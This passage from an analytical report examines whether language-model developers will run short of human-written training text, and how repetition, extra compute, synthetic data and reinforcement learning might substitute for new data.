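At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 910 billion parameters on √(20 × 10^26/6), or about 18 trillion, tokens. Kim and colleagues describe a ratio of about 2,000 as current practice for models that must be cheap to run. At that ratio, the same compute can train a model with 91 billion parameters on √(2,000 × 10^26/6), or about 180 trillion, tokens.

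| Tokens per parameter | Tokens for a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 200 | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Training on a hundred times more tokens per parameter requires ten times more text for the same compute, and a developer uses up the effective stock with a hundredth of the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes just under three years to grow a hundredfold, so this much overtraining brings the limit forward by about three years. This matches Epoch AI's projections, in which the stock lasts until 2028 without overtraining, until 2027 if the ratio of tokens to parameters is 5 times higher (100 tokens per parameter), and only until 2025 if it is 100 times higher.

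The largest models are unlikely to be trained on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run with as much compute as Grok 4's would have needed about 410 trillion tokens, more than the whole effective stock of human-written text. Developers usually reserve ratios this high for small models, because overtraining a large one costs too much. Meta used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only 214 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

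Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters, the active parameters, for each token. Because compute depends on the active parameters, a sparse model can process much more text with the same compute. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 10^25 FLOP. The training data amounts to 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter. The smaller model, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, reaches about 2,460 per active parameter.

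A developer that spent 10^26 FLOP training a model at the larger model's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 106 trillion tokens. That is almost six times what the standard ratio requires for the same compute, and roughly all the unique usable text on the indexed web.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six openly released models, suggests that sparsity reduces the compute a model needs but not the text. It compares a conventional model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model used about a seventh as many parameters for each token, yet it matched the conventional one or came within a few points on every test. Architectures that use less compute per token therefore make it more likely that a developer will run short of text before compute.

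### Has the forecast held so far?

The forecast's window began in 2026, and Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its estimate since 2024. Some developers publish the size of their training sets, which allows a partial check of the forecast. Epoch AI lists these disclosures up to August 2025, and later figures come from the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon and from *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
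|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 22 trillion |

The largest disclosed datasets doubled in size between 2024 and early 2025 and have barely grown since. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI lists a far larger figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this seems to be inferred from estimated compute, not disclosed by OpenAI.

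These totals include synthetic text as well as human writing. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's tokens are synthetic, and Motif 3's corpus includes synthetic questions and answers. The size of a token also varies a little, because each developer divides text differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers compared. About 70% of Motif 3's tokens come from datasets that Nvidia has released, so a new entrant can assemble most of a large corpus from text that others have already filtered.

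DeepSeek's figures suggest that a shortage of text did not cause the levelling off. Its 33 trillion training tokens are about a third of the estimated unique usable text. They also barely exceed its corpus of just over 32 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek repeated hardly any text, although repetition is the easiest remedy for a shortage. Its larger model also learned much more than the smaller one from nearly the same amount of text. Before post-training, the larger model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, against 30.1% for the smaller one. DeepSeek, at least, could still get much more from its existing text by using more computing power.

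If DeepSeek's standards are stricter than Epoch AI's, its corpus may have stopped growing because it had already collected everything it considered worth using. We know less about the companies with the most compute, which generally keep their dataset sizes secret. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data for this reason. If any developer is close to the limit, it is probably one that does not publish its dataset sizes. But to use the full effective stock in 2026, it would need a secret training set about nine times the size of DeepSeek's.

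### Private text, video and AI-written pages

The 300 trillion figure covers public text written by people. It includes pages that owners have closed to AI crawlers, so the stock developers can use is smaller. It also leaves out several other sources, which could make the total larger.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding both to a high estimate of the indexed web would delay the date when text runs out by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use much of this text, because using it would violate users' privacy, its quality is probably low, and rival companies control different parts of it.

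Their figure for messages is too low because they converted words to tokens incorrectly. At 0.8 words per token, an average message of 5.66 words contains about 7 tokens, not the 4.5 they used. The 100 billion messages that Meta's apps carried each day in 2020 therefore amount to about 260 trillion tokens a year, not 165 trillion. The correction makes little difference to the estimated date when text runs out. The private estimates also leave out companies' working records, which may be more valuable to a developer than a far larger number of chat messages.

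Images and video are harder to convert into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues treat an image, or a second of video, as equal to about 30 tokens of text, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video figure looks too low on their own assumptions. YouTube's users upload about a trillion seconds a year, or 300 trillion tokens over ten years, which is three times what the paper calculates for YouTube. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives about 4,300 trillion tokens for all video. However, 30 tokens a second is high if language models gain mostly speech from video, since speech supplies fewer than five tokens a second.

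Developers already train models on more than text. Moonshot AI trained its original Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), then trained it on another 15 trillion, including images and other media, to make Kimi K2.5, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The supply of video can also grow in a way that the supply of writing can't, because cameras can record without anyone composing anything. But it is much easier to count the tokens in an hour of video than to tell how much that video improves a model's writing or reasoning.

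AI-written pages make the web look larger without adding human text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is three times what the indexed web gains in a year at 3% growth, although only part of this output ends up on public pages. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on other models' output. Older crawls keep their value, but each new crawl needs more filtering to yield the same amount of human writing.

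### Chinese and other languages with less text

These totals combine all languages, so a developer who needs text in one language may run short much sooner. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at about 1.3% of web content and English at nearly half. On the indexed web, 1.3% is about 6.6 trillion raw tokens. If a fifth of those are usable, there are about 1.3 trillion usable tokens in Chinese, slightly fewer than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. The same calculation gives about 50 trillion for English.

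These shares are rough. English accounts for about 45% of pages in Common Crawl but only 20% of the web by another count that Villalobos and colleagues mention, which would leave a larger share for other languages. Chinese speakers also write far more than a crawler can reach. Stan notes that WeChat and Douyin, two of China's biggest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, build language models themselves, so the shortage may affect their competitors more.

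The scarcity of Chinese text has not obviously made Chinese models worse at Chinese. Before post-training, DeepSeek's larger model scored 90.8% on CMMLU, a broad test of knowledge in Chinese, and 90.1% on its English counterpart, MMLU. Much of what these tests cover appears in many languages, and a model can apparently learn it in one and use it in another. This doesn't help with knowledge that exists mainly in Chinese or that nobody has put online.

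China's government is trying to fill some of these gaps. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes a draft plan that the National Data Administration published in June 2026. The agency wants validated datasets by 2028 for scientific research, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, healthcare and other sectors, as well as for newer fields such as robotics and self-driving vehicles. The datasets would include code, images, audio and video as well as text. They would probably add few tokens compared with the trillions already on the web, and would mainly improve coverage.

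## How far can repetition and extra compute replace new data?

A developer that has run out of new text can still spend more compute on the text it has. It can train for several epochs, enlarge the model, or train several models and combine them. The standard loss formula can't show how much this helps, because it treats repeated tokens as new. To find out, researchers have trained models on small collections of text with far more compute than usual for that amount of text.

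### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They replaced the number of training tokens in the DeepMind formula with an effective number, D′, in which repeated tokens count for less:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

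U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Their estimate of R* was about 15. For four epochs, R is 3:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] ≈ 3.7U

Training a model on the same text four times works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

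The returns then shrink. Sixteen epochs count as about 10.5 epochs of new data, and D′ can never exceed 16U. Even on this optimistic formula, reaching that ceiling would remove only 55% of the loss due to limited data for a laboratory with 15 trillion tokens under DeepMind's original constants, and 64% under the refit.

The formula overstates the value of repeated data because it cannot represent overfitting. Under it, repeats can become worthless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that it predicted too low a loss for runs that went wrong, such as those with 44 epochs.

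Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without a fitted formula. For each run with repeated text, they found how much fresh text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of all repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula would still put the average at 0.88 after five epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison did worse than a single pass over the same text.

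### How to get more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues tried to find the lowest possible loss on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. Under the usual settings, extra compute soon stopped helping because the models overfit. Training a model with 300 million parameters for too many epochs raised its loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The best loss under these settings was 3.75.

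Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the relevant parameters back up. A memorised detail from a single passage gets less support and tends to fade. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs all tuned, larger models did better again, and the loss followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

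L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of the 3.43 limit, so a bigger model could improve on it only slightly.

The second remedy was an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. One explanation of why this works is that a single model tends to learn only some of the useful clues to the next token, and separately trained models learn different ones, so the average uses more of them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the limit for a single model of any size.

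Each model in an ensemble can also train for more epochs with less weight decay. This makes each model overfit more, which may help the models learn different things. Using larger models, as well as more of them, lowered the limit again.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
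| The same, with more epochs and less weight decay for each | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

With the usual settings, a developer would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to match 3.17. Both figures are extrapolations to infinite compute. For models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, the figure was 2.09 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open project has since gone further, training an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total on 100 million tokens to match a result that would normally take a billion.

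An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, avoids most of that compute. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on an already pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical dataset of 73 billion, and tested it on three sets of math problems. Its average score rose from 24.3% to 30.6% under the usual settings. Stronger weight decay did not help this time, but adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score to 34.5%, several epochs raised it to 35.8%, and averaging eight such models raised it to 40.6%. A single model trained on all 73 billion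 tokens scored 39.2%.

This comparison probably overstates the saving. The 73-billion-token run kept the original settings, and changing the batch size alone had added almost four points on the smaller dataset. A better-tuned run on the full dataset might well have scored best.

### When repetition does harm

Lovelace and colleagues added overfitting to the loss formula as a separate penalty. The simplest version is:

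L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the standard formula, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U, because a big model memorises a small text more easily. The constant P depends on the training method.

They fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. For runs with repeated text, this simple version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 approach. A more flexible version, in which each additional epoch does more damage than the one before, explained 99%.

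A formula can fit past runs well but predict new ones poorly, so Lovelace and colleagues used each of three formulas to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, then trained the three models and compared them. In one test, each model had 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The table gives each model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) and breaks down the loss that the flexible version predicts for it, leaving out the constant E.

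| Formula used | Parameters | Epochs | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Overfitting penalty | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2022) | 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) | 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (2026) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 17.73 |

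The largest model processed the fewest tokens, which hurt its performance, but its greater capacity and reduced overfitting more than made up for this. It also did best on 19 language tasks, though by a smaller margin. On those tasks, the model chosen with the 2023 formula did slightly worse than the one chosen with DeepMind's.

### Why the recommendations disagree

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues recommended the opposite: smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the difference to the 2023 formula's basic constants, which came from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's own one-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Constants fitted to the study's own runs explain 99%. The formula discounts extra parameters as well as repeated tokens, and the discount on parameters had mostly been compensating for the poorly fitting constants.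 With the better constants, that discount almost disappears and the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

This reanalysis is convincing about the formula but less so about the recommendation. Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. They trained one model at the size given by DeepMind's formula and another with 27% fewer parameters, and the smaller one did better. Nobody has repeated that test with the 2026 formula.

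The best balance between model size and number of epochs also depends on weight decay. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut the constant P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and the usual setting, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOP worsened perplexity slightly, from 22.91 to 23.13. With strong weight decay, the same doubling improved it from 21.66 to 20.34, and the best model at the higher budget had 1 billion parameters and trained for six epochs. Under the usual setting, the formula had called for 3 billion parameters and two epochs. The case for larger models and fewer epochs is therefore strongest when the training method does little to prevent overfitting.

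Results also depend on how researchers record the loss. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training, which includes the damage from any harmful epochs. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in training, as if the developer had stopped there. Their overfitting term depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of epochs, and they conclude that expensive data calls for smaller models and more epochs. In their fixed-budget example, the best choice when data is free is a model with 5.2 billion parameters and one pass over 320 billion tokens. At a price typical of licensed text, the best choice is 1.2 billion parameters and 80 passes over 6.3 billion tokens, and the predicted loss rises from 2.14 to 2.30. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers.

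Despite these differences, the newer formulas agree that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs separately for every combination of five model sizes and four amounts of text. Doubling the text helped their large models more, an interaction that the standard formula leaves out. They propose instead:

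L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

An outer exponent links the two inputs, as in the formula of Videau and colleagues. The new constant, ρ, sets how sharply the scarcer input dominates. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, the new formula predicted the loss at 400 million tokens with an error of about 0.006, compared with about 0.031 for the standard formula.

Their results show that a larger model helps little when the amount of text is the limit. With 100 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.35. By their formula, a model of unlimited size would reach about 3.31 on the same text and about 3.06 on twice as much.

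### Filter strictly and repeat, or keep more text?

A developer that keeps only the best web text, and so has to repeat it many times, might do better to relax the filter. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) ranks text by quality and reports that the top 1% worked best when the datasets from every quality level were the same size. When the top 1% came to only 26 million tokens, a looser filter worked better than repeating it. With larger collections and little repetition, the differences mostly disappeared.

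Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and tried no filter at all. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions worked better than the full sample. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. A model of that size even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear close together.

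But using poor text takes a lot of compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on a standard filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and nearly five years away if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. For now, filtering gives better results, but the usable share of the web should rise as compute grows.

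A developer short of one kind of text can also add another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when models were tested only on ordinary language.

Developers often repeat a small amount of high-quality text within a much larger body of fresh text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text. Repeating the data about five times worked best for mathematics, and fewer repetitions worked best for the others. Larger models tolerated slightly more repetition, which seems to contradict the usual finding that they overfit sooner.

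Chai and Xiong's results explain the contradiction. With a fixed amount of unique text, a larger model has more parameters per unique token. Under that condition, the best number of epochs in their tests fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number of epochs barely changed. Li and colleagues had increased the text in proportion to model size.

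### Do other kinds of model need less data?

Conventional language models predict text from left to right. Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass over the same text gives them a different prediction task. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, using enough compute for about 150 passes. It overtook a conventional model trained under matched conditions. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also reports an advantage for diffusion models on repeated data, but only beyond a certain amount of compute.

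Much of diffusion models' advantage may come from comparing them with poorly tuned conventional models. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for a conventional model of the same size. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the conventional model's was 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the two models are roughly equal when both use strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, not to the diffusion method as a whole.

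Conventional models can use the same technique. Xu and colleagues trained them to also predict the next token from partly hidden text, on top of strong weight decay. This was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, but it required a second calculation for every batch. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to a conventional model did not close the gap, but according to Xu and colleagues, Ni's team had kept the usual weight decay.

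Looped models pass each token through some of the same layers more than once, which uses more compute without adding parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that, in tests with heavily overtrained models of up to 1 billion parameters, looping reduced the text needed to reach a given loss by enough to lower total compute. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports a less favourable result from adding a loop to an existing model with 0.8 billion parameters. After training on 5 billion more tokens, each token was worth 1.18 ordinary ones but used about 1.25 times as much compute, counted by layers. Part of the reason may be that the model was already trained and had to learn to use the loop.

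### How much compute buys how much data

Replacing new data with repeated data takes little extra compute at first, but the amount needed then rises steeply. By the 2023 estimate, training for four epochs uses four times the compute of one epoch and is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much text, so little of the compute is wasted.

Chai and Xiong's results show where the gains from repetition and extra compute stop for one fixed training method. With 500 million unique tokens, their lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. This takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 43 times the compute of the best single-pass run. At that point, repeated tokens are worth about half as much as fresh ones, so the training is equivalent to a single pass over about 1.6 billion unique tokens. Within the range they tested, any further compute raised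 the predicted loss, whether it went into a larger model or more epochs.

Better methods move this limit, but further gains still take a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues went from one model to five and trained each for about twice as many epochs, which took roughly ten times the compute and raised the data saving from 2.09 to 3.75 times. Together, the tests suggest that a developer with enough compute can get results from a small collection of text that would otherwise require one several times larger, and perhaps ten times larger. None of them supports the idea that compute can replace text without limit, which the strong form of the compute claim would require for pretraining on a fixed stock of text.

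Repetition also adds quantity but not coverage, so it cannot fill gaps in what the text shows.

### From a billion parameters to the frontier

Most of this evidence comes from very small experiments. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens in their main experiments, and DeepSeek-V4's training corpus has 32 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their fitted exponents at frontier scale. Most of the tests also used dense models, while DeepSeek's model is sparse.

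The harm from repeating data depends more on the number of parameters per unique token than on the size of the model. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per unique token, and the best model in the 500-million-token test by Lovelace and colleagues had 4.4. DeepSeek's larger model has only 0.05, so it should overfit far less. By Chai and Xiong's formula, training it for four epochs instead of on four times as much fresh text would raise its loss by only about 0.007 per token. Li and colleagues found that a safe number of repetitions for a small model was also safe for a larger one with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, offers further support. Repeating data for a few epochs is therefore likely to raise loss only slightly at the frontier too, compared with using fresh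 data, and the 2023 comparison with 8.7 billion parameters gives this some direct support.

The larger data savings are harder to reproduce on large datasets, because they came from models that were very large relative to their training data. A model with seven parameters per token of DeepSeek's corpus would have about 220 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs, as Kim and colleagues did with their largest single model, would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 700 times as much as the largest known training run. They predict that their savings would persist with more text, but they base this on only four dataset sizes. Strong weight decay is the part of their method most likely to be useful soon, because it takes almost no extra resources to try.

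Chai and Xiong's limit gives a rough estimate of how long extra compute could keep helping at the frontier. If the best number of epochs and the best ratio of parameters to unique tokens stayed the same at larger scales, a developer training on all of the estimated 100 trillion unique usable tokens on the indexed web could use about 10^29 FLOP before extra compute stopped lowering the loss. That is around 200 times the compute of the largest known run, or a little over three years of growth at the current rate. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models behind the result, which had fewer than 400 million parameters, and a developer with less text would reach the limit much sooner.

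A tenfold saving in data would delay the shortage by only about 16 months if datasets resumed growing 2.4 times a year, because Epoch AI already assumes that repetition triples the usable stock when forecasting a shortage in 2028.

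## Can AI systems produce the training data they need?

A developer can have a language model write new training text, called synthetic data, instead of repeating old text. Models write far faster than people, but without outside input a model mostly rearranges what it has already learned. To get more than that, the developer has to supply something from outside the model, such as a document to work from, a test that rejects wrong answers, or a person who knows how a job is done. How well synthetic data works depends largely on which of these the developer can supply.

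### Rewriting old pages and writing new ones

A developer can have a model rewrite an existing web page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopaedia or as a series of questions and answers. The developer can also have the model write new text, such as a textbook chapter, from only keywords or an outline. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and datasets of up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the main synthetic datasets. The team trained models on each dataset alone and mixed with ordinary pages from Common Crawl.

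| Training data | Result compared with ordinary web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No better, and worse for larger models |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on larger datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |

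A finer search found that the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. Using a more capable model to rewrite the text did not reliably help. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopaedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

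The comparison probably overstates the benefit of synthetic text, because the ordinary pages were unfiltered. Kang and colleagues liken encyclopaedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering. Large developers already filter their text, so they have less to gain from rewriting it.

The team that studied training on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute has since tested rewriting in the same setting. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times, then trained a model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 before levelling off, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much real text. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totalled about 3.7 billion tokens. They had the same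 effect as another 96 million tokens of real text, or one real token for every 39 synthetic ones.

Keeping related texts together made the rewrites more useful. When Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a page into one long document, the gain rose to 1.64 times. In another method, they cut each page into pieces and had Llama write the reasoning that leads from each piece to the next. This raised the gain to 1.80 times with only about 2.2 billion synthetic tokens.

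Llama was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge that it passed on to the small model. A frontier developer has no model with more knowledge to use as the writer. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work even when the writer has trained only on the developer's own data, but they lacked the resources to test this directly. The weak results from the 70-billion-parameter writer give them some support, because a writer with more knowledge should have helped more if rewriting mainly passed on knowledge.

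The compute needed to rewrite text is not a major obstacle to training large models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Llama uses about 31 trillion operations to read an average page of 1,243 tokens and write a 708-token version, or 44 billion per new token. Training DeepSeek-V4's larger model on one token takes about 294 billion. Rewriting would therefore add roughly 15% to the compute needed to train that model on each new token once.

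### Model collapse

Suppose a developer trains a model, has it write a new dataset, trains a second model on that dataset, and repeats the process. Each dataset is only a sample of what the previous model could write, so rare material gradually disappears. If a fact appears on one page in 10,000, a new set of 10,000 pages has a 37% chance of leaving it out. Models trained only on that set can't recover the missing fact. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described this decline in *Nature* and called it model collapse. Many people took the finding as a sign that synthetic data would ruin future models.

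Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on throwing the old data away. In practice, human writing stays available and synthetic text is added to it. A simple statistical model shows how much this matters. Assume that every generation adds the same amount of data, and that random error in the first dataset adds one unit to the expected squared error. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is n units. If the data accumulates, the dataset from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its random error has 1/i of the effect, and so adds 1/i² to the squared error:

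1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten generations, the error is 10 units if new data replaces the old, and about 1.55 units if the data accumulates. The researchers saw the same contrast when they trained small language models. But the calculation covers only random errors. If models share a systematic fault, such as leaving out awkward details, adding more of their text doesn't average it out.

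According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic text could cause collapse even when it made up just 1% of the training data. That finding was based partly on a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues' own results only partly agree. They saw no decline from rewritten pages, and they projected that models trained on nearly any dataset containing synthetic text could eventually reach a lower loss than models trained on web text alone. But textbook-style data did cause the kind of damage that the collapse papers predict, especially in small datasets.

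The difference probably arises because a rewritten page keeps the subject and facts of its source, while a textbook chapter written from keywords depends on the model's habits. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, gives an example of such habits from a quick test. Claude could choose any historic event for a story, and three of its four stories were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. A Wikipedia article in the prompt would have supplied a subject and accurate facts.

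Developers therefore have little reason to worry about using a moderate amount of well-grounded synthetic text. The evidence is weaker for the long run, because Kang and colleagues tested only one generation and collapse builds up over many generations.

### How a checkable task turns compute into training data

Unlike rewriting, reinforcement learning can sometimes produce a solution that nobody has found. The developer needs only a reliable way to recognise a solution. For a programming task, that may be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

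In a common form of RL, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and four are right. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt receives 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Running the model 16 times has produced four worked solutions that no person had to write. Developers can also save such solutions and use them as ordinary training examples.

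If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every attempt receives zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks must be hard for the current model, but not so hard that it always fails. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard that developers want a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 16 has a 28% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. At 0.1%, a developer would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. More compute therefore lets developers train on harder tasks, but each tenfold drop in the success rate requires about ten times as many attempts.

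Tasks also become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A developer that keeps improving its model needs a steady supply of harder tasks, even if it has plenty of processors.

### The ceiling on RL with a fixed set of tasks

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which proposed the S-shaped curve for RL, comes close to testing what happens when compute grows but data does not. Its researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with another 1,000 held out for testing, and increased compute by repeatedly training on the same problems. The longest run took 100,000 processor-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

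For the best method, the fitted ceiling was a success rate of 61%, give or take two points. The steepness of the curve, s, was about 2 in one set of fits. With C_mid again as the halfway point, the share of the possible gain achieved with compute C is then:

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)²)

The model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

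Several changes raised the ceiling. In an earlier version of the method, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also helped. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, passed the smaller model's final score using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* did not test how the ceiling changes with the number or variety of problems, so the 61% ceiling can't be attributed to a shortage of tasks alone.

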